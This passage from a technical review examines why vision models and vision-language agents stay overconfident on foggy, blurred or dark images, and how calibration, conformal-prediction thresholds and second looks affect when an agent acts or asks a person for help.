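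Engineers can't rely on the drift to a default, though. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network, and they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go. They also measured how close predictions came to the default, not whether confidence fell as fast as accuracy. If a network's accuracy drops from 95% to 50% while its confidence drops from 95% to 75%, its confidence has moved in the right direction, but the network is still badly overconfident.

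Confidence can also stay high because the model falls back on what was most common in its training data. If 97% of the crossings in that data were empty, the best guess without any view of the crossing is "empty" with a confidence of 0.97, and a vehicle that needs a confidence of 0.90 to proceed would drive on. That confidence is right on average if 97% of the crossings the vehicle meets are also empty, but it is too high outside a school at the end of the day, when children are more likely to be crossing.

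### Corrections fitted on clean images

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images corrects only for the network's overconfidence on those images. Suppose a network with two possible answers has a confidence of 0.98 on clean images and is right 95% of the time. A temperature of 1.32 lowers its confidence to 0.95. In fog, the network is right 60% of the time, but the same temperature lowers its confidence only from 0.95 to 0.90. Matching its confidence to its accuracy in fog would take a temperature of about 7.3, which would lower its confidence on clean images to 0.63.

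Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided the classic evidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They measured calibration on all 80 combinations of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 16 corruption types and five severities. The table shows the median and 75th-percentile ECE across these combinations.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median / upper quartile | ImageNet: median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
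| No correction | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but it left large calibration errors under the worst corruptions. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked better, probably because the networks disagree more on damaged images, which lowers their average confidence. On partly scrambled advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

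*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, with a simple classifier on top of each. They classified satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. By the third of five cloud severities, average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling did not reduce the ECE at that severity, which rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

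Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped much either. Lehmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the encoders' ranking on clean images and their ranking at the third cloud severity, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that represents its own uncertainty. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

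In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under natural changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new region. Calibration under these changes improved when they added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for calibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. However, adding textures often worsened calibration in the original conditions, the same trade-off as in the fog example. When they combined several models into an ensemble, adding textures often made calibration worse.

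These experiments show that the choice of calibration images affects the result. They explain why a common fix fails, but not why a network was overconfident in the first place.

### Training a network to ignore damage

Engineers often train networks on blurred, darkened or noisy copies of images, with the original labels. This can make a network more accurate on poor images. It also rewards the network for giving the same answer with full confidence whether the copy is sharp or blurred, so the network may learn to ignore signs of blur. If it is later given an image too blurred for it to recognize, it has lost the cue that could have lowered its confidence.

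Lehmann and colleagues found a pattern that partly fits this account. They corrupted images and measured how similar each encoder's features stayed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged about 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell about as much in both groups, but the first group made confident mistakes more often. Wrong answers with confidence above 0.9, on images whose features had changed more than the median, made up about 14% of test images for the first group and 6% for the second. In all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, encoders with steadier features tended to have a larger rise in ECE, although the link was statistically significant in only six.

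Robustness training probably doesn't explain this. One encoder, Panopticon, had steady features, with a similarity of 0.79, but made the fewest of these confident mistakes, at 3%. And if training on damaged images caused the overconfidence, the encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs should have been more overconfident than the satellite encoders, but they were less so. Their kind of training typically includes blur and colour changes, while the satellite encoders' training relied mostly on cropping, flipping and hiding parts of images. However, the two groups also differed in size and design, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

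Whether confidence stays high when perception fails probably depends on what the training rewards. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every answer equal probability on noise images. For CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.33 on house numbers, while the error rate on ordinary test images stayed at 8.87%. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other everyday things, confidence barely moved from 0.76. A crossing in fog looks more like an everyday photograph than like noise, so this training might not help much there. Du and colleagues' method is closer to the problem of degraded perception, since it rewards a VLM's confidence on clean and noisy versions of the same image.

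Another option is to change the network's design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class that becomes the most probable one as inputs move far from the training data. The paper proves that confidence in the original classes then can't become arbitrarily high. This removes the problem in Hein's theorem, but a blurred photograph may not be far enough from the training data for the guarantee to matter.

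### Answers that come from language habits

A VLM also learns from text, which gives it expectations about what an image will show. Suppose a computer-use agent has to read a blurred button at the bottom of a form, where "Submit" is 50 times as likely as all the alternatives combined. If the blur removes all the visual evidence, the agent can still be 98% confident (50 / 51) that the button says "Submit", even on the rare form where it says "Delete".

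An ideal observer would also use such expectations. Using them becomes a mistake if they are stronger than the real frequencies justify, or if they override what the image shows.

*ThermEval* (2026) tested whether the temperature estimates of a VLM, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, followed the thermal images it was given, which show heat as colour or brightness. The researchers altered the pixels on people's foreheads, chests and noses to make them one, two or three degrees warmer or cooler. The model's estimates clustered on a few preferred values, whatever the pixels showed. Its errors shrank when the true temperature went up and grew sharply when it went down, as expected if the estimates were too high and hardly moved. For example, if a model always answers 37 degrees and the true value is 35, warming the image by two degrees removes the error and cooling it by two doubles it. After additional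 training on the task, the model's errors grew with the size of the change in both directions, which suggests that it relied more on the pixels, though it was still not precise.

This is fairly direct evidence that habit can override an image, but the images were not degraded and the test measured estimates, not confidence. At the other extreme, Asadi and colleagues tested models with missing images, and Xie and colleagues tested them with black driving images, so the models had only the question to go on. Neither study shows how the influence of language grows as an image gradually gets worse.

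Expectations about the answer can't explain every case either. In Fauzan and Surya's fog study, models scored close to chance on plain grey images, so the wording of the questions helped little, yet one model still stated 90% confidence.

### When the stated number is a learned phrase

A model produces "90%" the same way it produces any other text, so it may learn the number as the usual thing to write after an answer. Ferdous suggests this explanation for Qwen2-VL, whose stated confidence hardly changed under any kind of damage. Ferdous also warns that the prompt may have contributed, because the study used only one template to ask that model for its confidence.

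In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (a different study from *Mirage* by Asadi and colleagues), Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined where models' stated confidence comes from. The models described an image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The main comparison was between Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration, a version of the same model trained further to make its confidence match its accuracy.

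The first test replaced one part of what the model had written and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the 11 possible ratings before and after. It measured the difference on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), and counted values up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often there was almost no change for the models with four billion parameters, as a range across four sets of mathematical questions.

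| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The replacement descriptions were meant to match the image, and the replacement reasoning led to the same answer, so there was often no reason for confidence to change. The last row is more worrying, because a different answer to the same question should usually have a different confidence.

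In the second test, Yang and colleagues hid some or all of the model's reasoning from it when it rated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. The model could still use the image, the question and its answer, so it may have judged the answer afresh. Still, the result shows that its confidence depended little on the reasoning it had written.

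When the models wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", Qwen3-VL's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and VL-Calibration's in 49.0%. Neither model's confidence fell systematically. Some of these rechecks may have confirmed the answer, in which case confidence should not have fallen.

The strongest test used about 18,300 pairs of texts for each of the three parts, drawn from ten benchmarks. The texts in each pair differed by only one mistake, such as a wrong colour or count in the description, a faulty reasoning step or a wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mistake lowered the smaller Qwen3-VL model's confidence by only 0.059 on average, and VL-Calibration's by 0.053. For the eight-billion-parameter versions, the drops were 0.084 and 0.065. Mistakes in the image description generally had the least effect. Some mistakes were hard to spot, since another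 VLM picked out the faulty text in only about three quarters of the pairs, but the drops in confidence are still small.

Calibration training improved the usual scores. For the smaller model, it cut the ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised the error-detection AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty, without checking whether it had read a particular image correctly. For example, it might state 90% confidence on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and be right at those rates.

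VL-Calibration's confidence therefore helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. But if it depends mainly on the type of question, blurring the image won't lower it, and an easy question about an unreadable image would still get 90%. Yang and colleagues did not test degraded images, so this is a prediction.

### How a system can hide a poor view

A network can respond sensibly to its input and still be overconfident about the world if another component has removed the signs of a poor view. Image enhancement could do this. If fog reduces an object's contrast to a tenth, software can multiply the contrast by ten, but this also multiplies the noise. A second program may then smooth the noise away, leaving a picture that looks clear even though much of its detail is a guess. An enhancement program that has learned what digits look like could turn a smudge on an invoice into a crisp "8".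 The next network might then be 99% confident that it sees an "8", which is correct for the enhanced image even if the invoice shows a different digit.

Tracking can keep confidence high after a detection is out of date. A tracker keeps an object in the car's model of the scene when the detector misses it for a few frames, which is useful when a cyclist passes behind a lorry. But if the tracker also keeps the object's last confidence score, say 0.95, the software that plans the car's path can't distinguish a two-second-old sighting from a fresh one. The confidence should fall as the sighting gets older, as in the belief update described earlier.

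Uncertainty can also disappear when one component passes on only its most likely answer. Suppose a text-recognition model assigns a 55% probability to a blurred total being 1,340 and passes "1,340" to a language model. However well calibrated the language model is, nothing in the text it receives indicates that the number is uncertain. This loss adds up over several steps. If three components in a row are each right 90% of the time when their input is correct, and an early mistake always makes the final output wrong, that output is right only 73% of the time, though the last component may still report 90% confidence.

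These arguments are based on how such systems work, not on measurements. The experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closest to testing the last one, because it changed what a network passes on. In their task, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining to answer earned nothing. One network learned only which label was right, while another learned to predict the points for each label and for declining.

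With ten equally common labels, guessing without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As images became noisier, the second network's predicted scores drifted towards −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining, so it declined more often. The first network almost never declined, because declining was never the right label in its training. The two networks scored about the same on familiar images, but the second network's lead grew as images became less familiar. The same drift to a default can therefore lead to caution or to guessing, depending on what engineers train the network to predict. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the first network, which had no confidence threshold.

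### Which causes researchers have tested

The table separates causes that researchers have tested by intervention from those that rest on correlation or argument.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores grow away from the training data | Trained networks to be unsure about noise, which lowered their confidence on it | Whether this matters for ordinary blur or fog |
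| Correction fitted on clean images | Added unrelated images to the calibration set, which improved calibration in new conditions | How to avoid worse calibration on clean images |
| Training to ignore damage | Nothing, only compared existing encoders | Whether such training causes overconfidence at all |
| Language habits | Altered the temperatures in images, which the model's estimates did not follow | How habits affect confidence as images get worse |
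| Stated confidence as a learned phrase | Replaced, hid or falsified parts of the model's text, which moved confidence little | Whether degraded images would give the same result |
| Loss of uncertainty between components | Had a network predict points instead of labels, which made it decline more often | How much enhancement, tracking and label passing contribute in real systems |

Several causes can also act at once. Suppose an agent reads an enhanced screenshot, fills in an unreadable word from habit and then writes "90%" because it usually does. Removing the enhancement would not lower its stated confidence, because the other two causes would remain. An experiment that changes one thing at a time could therefore miss an important cause.

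## Can a confidence threshold keep its promise when conditions change?

A confidence threshold can limit errors to a chosen rate, but usually only in conditions like those in which engineers set it. Conformal prediction turns almost any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. If images then become darker or blurrier, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may make many more errors without asking for help much more often. There are several fixes, but each needs information that an agent with a poor view may not have.

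### From a score to a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. An agent can proceed if the set contains one answer and ask a person if it contains several. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

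Suppose a computer-use agent reads the second digit of invoice totals, and its engineers want the set to miss the right digit at most 20% of the time. They call this limit α, so α = 0.2. They take nine invoices that the model did not see in training and note the probability it gives to the right digit on each:

0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

Subtracting each from 1 gives an error score, from 0.02 for the best reading to 0.90 for the worst. With n calibration examples, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

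k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.65. On a new invoice, the set therefore contains every digit with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives 0.55 to "3" and 0.40 to "8", both digits are in the set and the agent asks. If it gives 0.90 to "3", the agent continues.

If the tenth invoice comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. So it lands in the first eight 80% of the time, and in those cases the set contains the right digit. This proof does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated.

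It does require the new invoice to be interchangeable with the calibration invoices, which statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption holds when all the images are drawn at random from one mix of clear and dark ones, but not when a dark image follows nine clear ones.

The share of prediction sets that contain the right answer is called "coverage" in papers, but "containment rate" is clearer because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of cases an agent handles itself. The promised rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for any one set can be higher or lower. With only nine calibration examples, there is a 7% chance that the true containment rate is below 60%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which typically gives a rate between 88% and 92% for a target of 90%.

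The promised miss rate is also an average over all invoices, so the rate can be higher among those the agent handles alone. If 20% of all invoices are misses, and they all fall in the half that the agent handles alone, 40% of its unaided readings are wrong.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. Its system, KnowNo, gives a language model an instruction and a written description of the scene. The instruction might be to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those above the conformal cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise a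 person chooses.

The main tests used PaLM 2-L, a Google model that much stronger ones have since replaced. On real robots, the results were:

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Attempts with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| The same, without help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| The same, without help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

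In the kitchen, the plans met the target but the completed tasks did not, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses.

Ren and colleagues tested uncertainty from ambiguous instructions and did not vary image quality. Their guarantee assumes that the written description of the scene is correct. If a dirty lens makes an object detector report one bowl instead of two, the description gives the language model no basis for asking which bowl is meant. Ren and colleagues left uncertainty in perception to future work.

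Later work has mostly reduced the number of questions or applied the method to other models. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets so that the robot asks less often. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares conformal thresholds with a trained predictor of when a vision-language-action model (VLA) needs help, and tests both methods with moved objects and unfamiliar ones. It states that the conformal guarantee formally holds only when calibration and test attempts come from the same distribution. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses conformal prediction, under the same assumption, to limit how often a system rewords an instruction when rewording would not help.

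### A limit on wrong clicks

For an agent that clicks "Pay", the most relevant number is the share of wrong clicks among those it makes without help. *SafeGround* limits this share. It samples ten clicks for the same target, divides the screen into small squares, and groups neighbouring squares that get many clicks into regions. Its uncertainty score combines how nearly the second most-clicked region matches the first, how evenly the clicks spread over all regions, and how little they concentrate in one. The score is about 0.02 if all ten clicks land in one square, and 0.7 if they split evenly between two squares on different buttons.

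SafeGround bases its threshold on a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The method accepts a candidate threshold only if the calibration data make it implausible that the true share of wrong answers is above the limit.

Suppose a threshold accepts 50 calibration clicks, and five of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but a true error rate of 20% would still produce five or fewer errors about one time in 20. These clicks are therefore enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 20%, but not that it is below 10%. Even if all 50 clicks were right, they would only support a limit of about 6%.

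The more thresholds a method tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. Learn Then Test corrects for this by making each test stricter, or by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. SafeGround's published algorithm tries every threshold without either correction and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if a stricter one failed. The real confidence may therefore be below the stated 95%, although the average share of wrong clicks over 100 random splits of the data stayed below each limit.

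The tests used ScreenSpot-Pro, the same set of professional software tasks that Li and colleagues used to study click confidence. When a click was too uncertain, SafeGround passed the task to Gemini 3 Pro, which got 53.3% of the tasks right when used alone.

| Agent | Right clicks alone | Strictest reported limit it met | Right clicks with handover at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 34% wrong | 58.7% |
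| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 34% wrong | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 34% wrong | 53.7% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 46% wrong | 53.1% |

Holo1.5-7B and Gemini together beat either model alone, presumably because each gets some clicks right that the other gets wrong. But a limit of 34% allows about one in three accepted clicks to be wrong, which is far too many for payments. GTA1-7B could not meet even that limit, because its uncertainty score barely separated right clicks from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.75 to 0.82 for the others). When a model can't meet the limit, the calibration step returns no threshold, so engineers find out before deployment.

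The calibration and test tasks were random splits of one benchmark, with no degraded screenshots, so the test met the exchangeability assumption by design.

### The same threshold in the dark

The earlier model of a single fact and a noisy reading shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the blurred digit is either a "3" or an "8". The agent gets a reading whose noise has standard deviation s, and it always computes probabilities as if s were 0.5, the correct value for clear images. Engineers calibrate the sets on a large number of clear images so that they contain the right digit 99% of the time. This requires the agent to include every digit to which it gives a probability of at least 0.21. Later the images get darker and s rises.

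| True s | Sets with the right digit | How often the agent asks | How often it would have to ask to keep 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (clear) | 99% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 88% | 8% | 62% |
| 2 (dark) | 72% | 6% | 90% |

In the dark, the agent makes 28 errors per 100 readings instead of one, but asks only slightly more often. It still mistakes the extreme readings that noise produces for strong evidence.

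Tests on real images show a milder version of this. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tested three models that match images to text labels, setting thresholds for a 90% containment rate on clean photographs and then adding noise, compression or motion blur. From the lowest severity to the highest, the average containment rate fell from 91% to 87% for CLIP, from 88% to 76% for OpenCLIP and from 89% to 70% for SigLIP. The sets grew to between 146 and 271 of the 1,000 possible labels under the heaviest noise, but this was not enough to keep containment at 90%. These results come from a score that adds up the probabilities of all the more likely labels. With the simpler score from the invoice example, containment fell to between 15% and 32% under strong corruption.

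An acceptable average can also hide very poor results for some objects. When Sharma and Dutta blurred photographs of cars, overall containment stayed near 91% until the most severe blur. For the worst-affected type of car, containment was between 9% and 20% at every severity. A vehicle could similarly meet its overall target while regularly missing one kind of pedestrian.

### Calibrating for each condition

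Engineers can run the calibration separately for clear, dim and dark images and give each condition its own threshold. *KEPT* (2026) does this for robots that must keep a safe margin from walls while navigating in fog. With one margin for all conditions, the robot came too close to walls in the foggy part of a route and treated open passages as closed in the clear part. KEPT estimates how severe the fog is from sensor readings, sorts it into four classes and calibrates a margin for each.

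This repair needs a way to recognise the condition without knowing the right answer, and enough labelled examples of every condition. For a containment rate of 99%, the formula for k requires at least 99 examples per condition. With fewer, the cut-off would exceed the largest score and every answer would enter the set. Five levels of darkness combined with five levels of blur make 25 conditions, which require at least 2,475 examples. If a fog class has too few examples, KEPT merges it with a neighbouring class, but the guarantee then holds only for the two classes together.

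Extra examples can come from deliberately altering scenes, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did for robot failure detection. These examples help only if the alterations resemble the damage the agent will encounter.

Engineers could also calibrate on the worst condition they expect. Sharma and Dutta found that when thresholds were set on sketches, which the models find harder, the predicted sets of labels included the right one for about 93% of ordinary photographs, but when thresholds were set on photographs, the sets included it for only 86% of sketches. But in the example of the two digits, a threshold that still achieves 99% in the dark would make the agent ask about almost every clear image.

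### Reweighting the calibration data

If the calibration set has the right kinds of images in the wrong proportions, engineers can give more weight to the kinds that are more common in use than in the set. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images are clear and 100 are dark, but half of the images in use are dark. Each image's weight is its condition's share in use divided by its share in the calibration set, which is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for a clear image and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for a dark one. Engineers then set the cut-off using the weighted ranking of scores.

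Heavy weights make the result depend on few images. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360

The 1,000 images therefore give about as stable a threshold as 360 equally weighted ones. If dark images made up only 1% of the calibration set, the effective sample size would fall to about 40. If the set contained no dark images, reweighting it could not help.

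Engineers also have to know the new proportions. That is feasible for a few weather categories, but much harder if the weights depend on the full content of each image. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the method as suited to known changes in the inputs that leave the relation between inputs and right answers unchanged. A new invoice design that puts the tax where the total used to be would break that relation. The guarantee also covers the new mix as a whole, so the agent could still make most of its errors when it is dark.

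Sharma and Dutta tested a related approach, Conf-OT, which uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to realign the scores of old and new images. On sketches, it raised the share of CLIP's sets that contained the right answer from 86% to 90%, but for the worst-affected label, the sets still never contained it.

### Adjusting the threshold from recent errors

An agent that learns whether its past answers were right can adjust its threshold as it works. The standard method is adaptive conformal inference, which updates the error limit after each answer:

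new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast α adjusts. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.005, every miss lowers α by 0.0045, which makes the sets larger, and every success raises it by 0.0005. Engineers don't need to detect darkness or know what has changed.

The method reacts only after the agent has made errors. Lowering α from 0.10 to zero, the point at which the agent always asks, takes at least 23 misses. A larger γ would react faster but would also make α fluctuate more in steady conditions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) treats slow adaptation as the main problem. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) instead checks the share of misses over blocks of recent cases, since a jump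 in that share shows that the old cut-off no longer fits.

The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate over the long run. An agent that never misses in 900 clear cases and always misses in 100 foggy ones still meets the 10% limit.

Late feedback makes the problem worse. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that with a delay of τ steps, the rule splits into τ separate sequences, each updated only once every τ steps. Suppose a vehicle makes 30 predictions a second and finds out ten seconds later whether each was right. It then runs 300 sequences, each updated once every ten seconds, so the 23 misses would take almost four minutes, and the vehicle may have left the fog by then.

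El Halabi and Brandt compare the feedback delay with how long past errors remain informative. If fog patches last 20 seconds and feedback takes a minute, the ratio is 3, and the vehicle adjusts to weather that has already passed. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well for one type of data and less well for two others.

The agent doesn't always get feedback on its mistakes. If it misreads a digit and pays the wrong amount, the supplier may complain weeks later or not at all. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies systems that have to request the correct answers they learn from. If an agent learns only from cases where it asked for help, it never finds out about its confident mistakes, so a person should also check a random sample of the answers it was sure of.

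### Checking the image before the model sees it

A separate program can check each image first and reject those that are too degraded, so the model answers only when conditions resemble the calibration data. Tesla's degradation detection system is a check of this general kind.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to set the thresholds for such a check and for the answers together. On a collection of small photographs, they limited the share of normal images rejected to 5% and the share of misses among the remaining sets to 1%. The check caught more than 99% of images from a different collection. However, the check's guarantee limits only how many normal images it wrongly rejects, not how many bad images get through. A slightly darker version of a familiar scene is probably harder to catch than an image from another collection.

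Image quality is also a poor measure of readability. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) points out that a detector may still work well on an image that is poor all over, while a small local fault can hide a pedestrian and barely change the overall quality score. A sharpness test also would not detect that a screenshot is outdated.

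The check can be unreliable too. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026), GPT-4o checks each photograph for ten problems, including blur and poor lighting, before another model makes a diagnosis. GPT-4o sometimes gives different answers for the same photograph. The paper proposes training a small, cheap model to copy GPT-4o's decisions. This would make the threshold adjustable, but the small model could also copy GPT-4o's mistakes.

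Some checks act on only part of an image. *REDACT* (2026) presents a method for robots that move over obstacles. The method compares predictions from different regions of the camera image and drops any region whose disagreement with the rest exceeds 99% of the readings from clean images. The paper treats these thresholds as approximate in use, partly because dropping regions changes what the robot observes next.

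A check is especially useful after software tries to repair an image. *REVIVE* (2026) repairs images from vehicle cameras affected by vandalism. The vehicle's detector found 59% of objects in the unrepaired images but only 30% in the repaired ones. It found 61% when a quality check accepted 26% of the repairs and kept the unrepaired image in all other cases. Nearly all the benefit of the check came from blocking bad repairs.

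### Errors over many steps

Limiting errors at each step does not ensure that a long task will succeed. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. To complete the task 95% of the time, the agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time at each step. That would require a much stricter threshold, and the agent would have to ask many more questions.

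Ren and colleagues avoid this calculation by calibrating on whole tasks. For each calibration task, they take the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, and compute the cut-off from these minimums. The guarantee then applies to the whole task, even if the steps affect one another. KnowNo met its 75% target for sorting toy food this way, although it asked for help at 58% of steps.

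Calibration on whole tasks still depends on the conditions in those tasks. A smeared lens can cause errors at every step, and the cut-off allows for this only if smeared lenses were as common in the calibration tasks as they are in use. The calibration tasks also include only steps where every earlier action was right, so they don't cover an agent that has misread a screen and opened the wrong form.

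### When the agent asks almost every time

An agent that always asks for help can meet any error limit, as long as the person answers correctly, so a guarantee is uninformative unless we also know how often the agent asks. KnowNo met its guarantee on the toy food, but someone had to help in 92% of attempts.

Sometimes the confidence score is the problem. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give valid sets, but those sets are random selections of answers, large enough to include the right one as often as promised. Sharma and Dutta had a similar problem when they tried to calibrate a separate threshold for every label. With five or fewer examples per label, each set contained all 1,000 labels. Raising the target containment rate did not solve the problem either. With a target of 99.9%, CLIP's sets for sketches grew to an average of 453 labels, but for the worst-affected label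 they contained the right answer only 31% of the time.

Better scores can reduce such questions. When Sharma and Dutta accepted only the sketches whose set held a single label, they kept between 18% and 41% of the sketches, depending on the model, and the containment rate was close to the 90% target. The method doesn't guarantee that rate, because selecting cases by set size changes the mix of images. In Ferdous's test in severe low light, clean-image thresholds blocked the 7B model's errors but let through some of the 2B model's, which also shows how much the score matters.

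In other cases, the problem is the image. The agent that reads dark digits at s = 2 has to ask 90% of the time to keep its 99% promise. A better confidence score could not lower that figure, because the reading contains too little information. The agent would need a better image to ask less often without making more errors. By Chow's rule, asking that often can still be the right choice if errors are serious enough.

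## When should an agent look again before acting or asking?

An agent should look again when the benefit is likely to outweigh the effort. A second look helps only if it could change the agent's decision and doesn't have the same fault as the first. Robots that explore a home to answer questions now answer more accurately and with fewer looks than in 2024, and a small program that monitors the screen has reduced the time computer-use agents waste. None of these tests used deliberately blurred or darkened images, so they don't show whether agents look again more often as their view gets worse.

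### A third choice besides acting and asking

An agent whose view is too poor to act on may be able to get a better one instead of asking. A robot can move its camera, a vehicle can check its radar, and a computer-use agent can zoom in, wait for a page to load or take a new screenshot. Researchers call it active perception when an agent treats deciding when and how to sense as part of its task.

How an agent should look again depends on what was wrong with its first view. Enlarging a blurred screenshot adds no information, but zooming in on the page itself makes the software redraw the text with more pixels. Taking a new screenshot helps if the old one is out of date, but not if the problem is low resolution.

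### What a second look is worth

Suppose a delivery robot is 80% sure that a house number is 3 rather than 8. The penalty is 20 for delivering to the wrong house, 1 for asking the customer, and 0.2 for moving closer to take a second reading. Without a second reading, delivering has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 1 for asking, so the robot should ask.

Now suppose the second reading is right 90% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first. The two readings agree in two cases:

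both right: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

both wrong: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

They therefore agree 74% of the time, and when they do, the robot's confidence rises to 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973. Delivering then has an expected cost of 0.027 × 20 = 0.54, which is less than the cost of asking, so the robot delivers.

In the other 26% of cases the readings disagree. The robot's best guess is then 8, with a confidence of 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. Delivering on that guess would cost about 6.2 on average, so the robot asks. The whole plan costs:

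0.2 + 0.74 × 0.54 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.86

That beats asking at once. If fog makes the second reading right only 70% of the time, the result changes:

| | Second reading 90% right | Second reading 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the readings agree | 74% | 62% |
| Confidence if they agree | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| Expected cost of delivering then | 0.54 | 1.94 |
| Best action if they agree | Deliver | Ask |
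| Best action if they disagree | Ask | Ask |
| Cost of the whole plan | 0.86 | 1.20 |

In fog, the robot would ask no matter what the second reading showed, so it should ask at once and avoid the 0.2 penalty for that reading. Planning for two foggy readings doesn't help either, because that plan has a penalty of about 1.27. With these penalties, a single extra reading is worth taking only if it is right at least 87% of the time.

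The same calculation shows when to stop looking. If the first two clear readings agree, taking a third with the same penalty lowers the expected remaining loss from 0.54 to about 0.38, so it is worth taking. If all three agree, delivering has an expected loss of 0.06. The penalty for another reading is larger than that, so the robot should deliver.

### When both looks share a fault

A smear on the lens could make a 3 look like an 8 in both readings. Suppose the second reading sometimes just repeats the first, and is otherwise independent and right 90% of the time. A robot that ignores the chance of a repeat will be 97.3% confident whenever the readings agree, and will deliver.

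| Chance that the second reading is a copy | Accuracy when the readings agree | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 95% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 87% | 2.53 |
| 100% | 80% | 4.20 |

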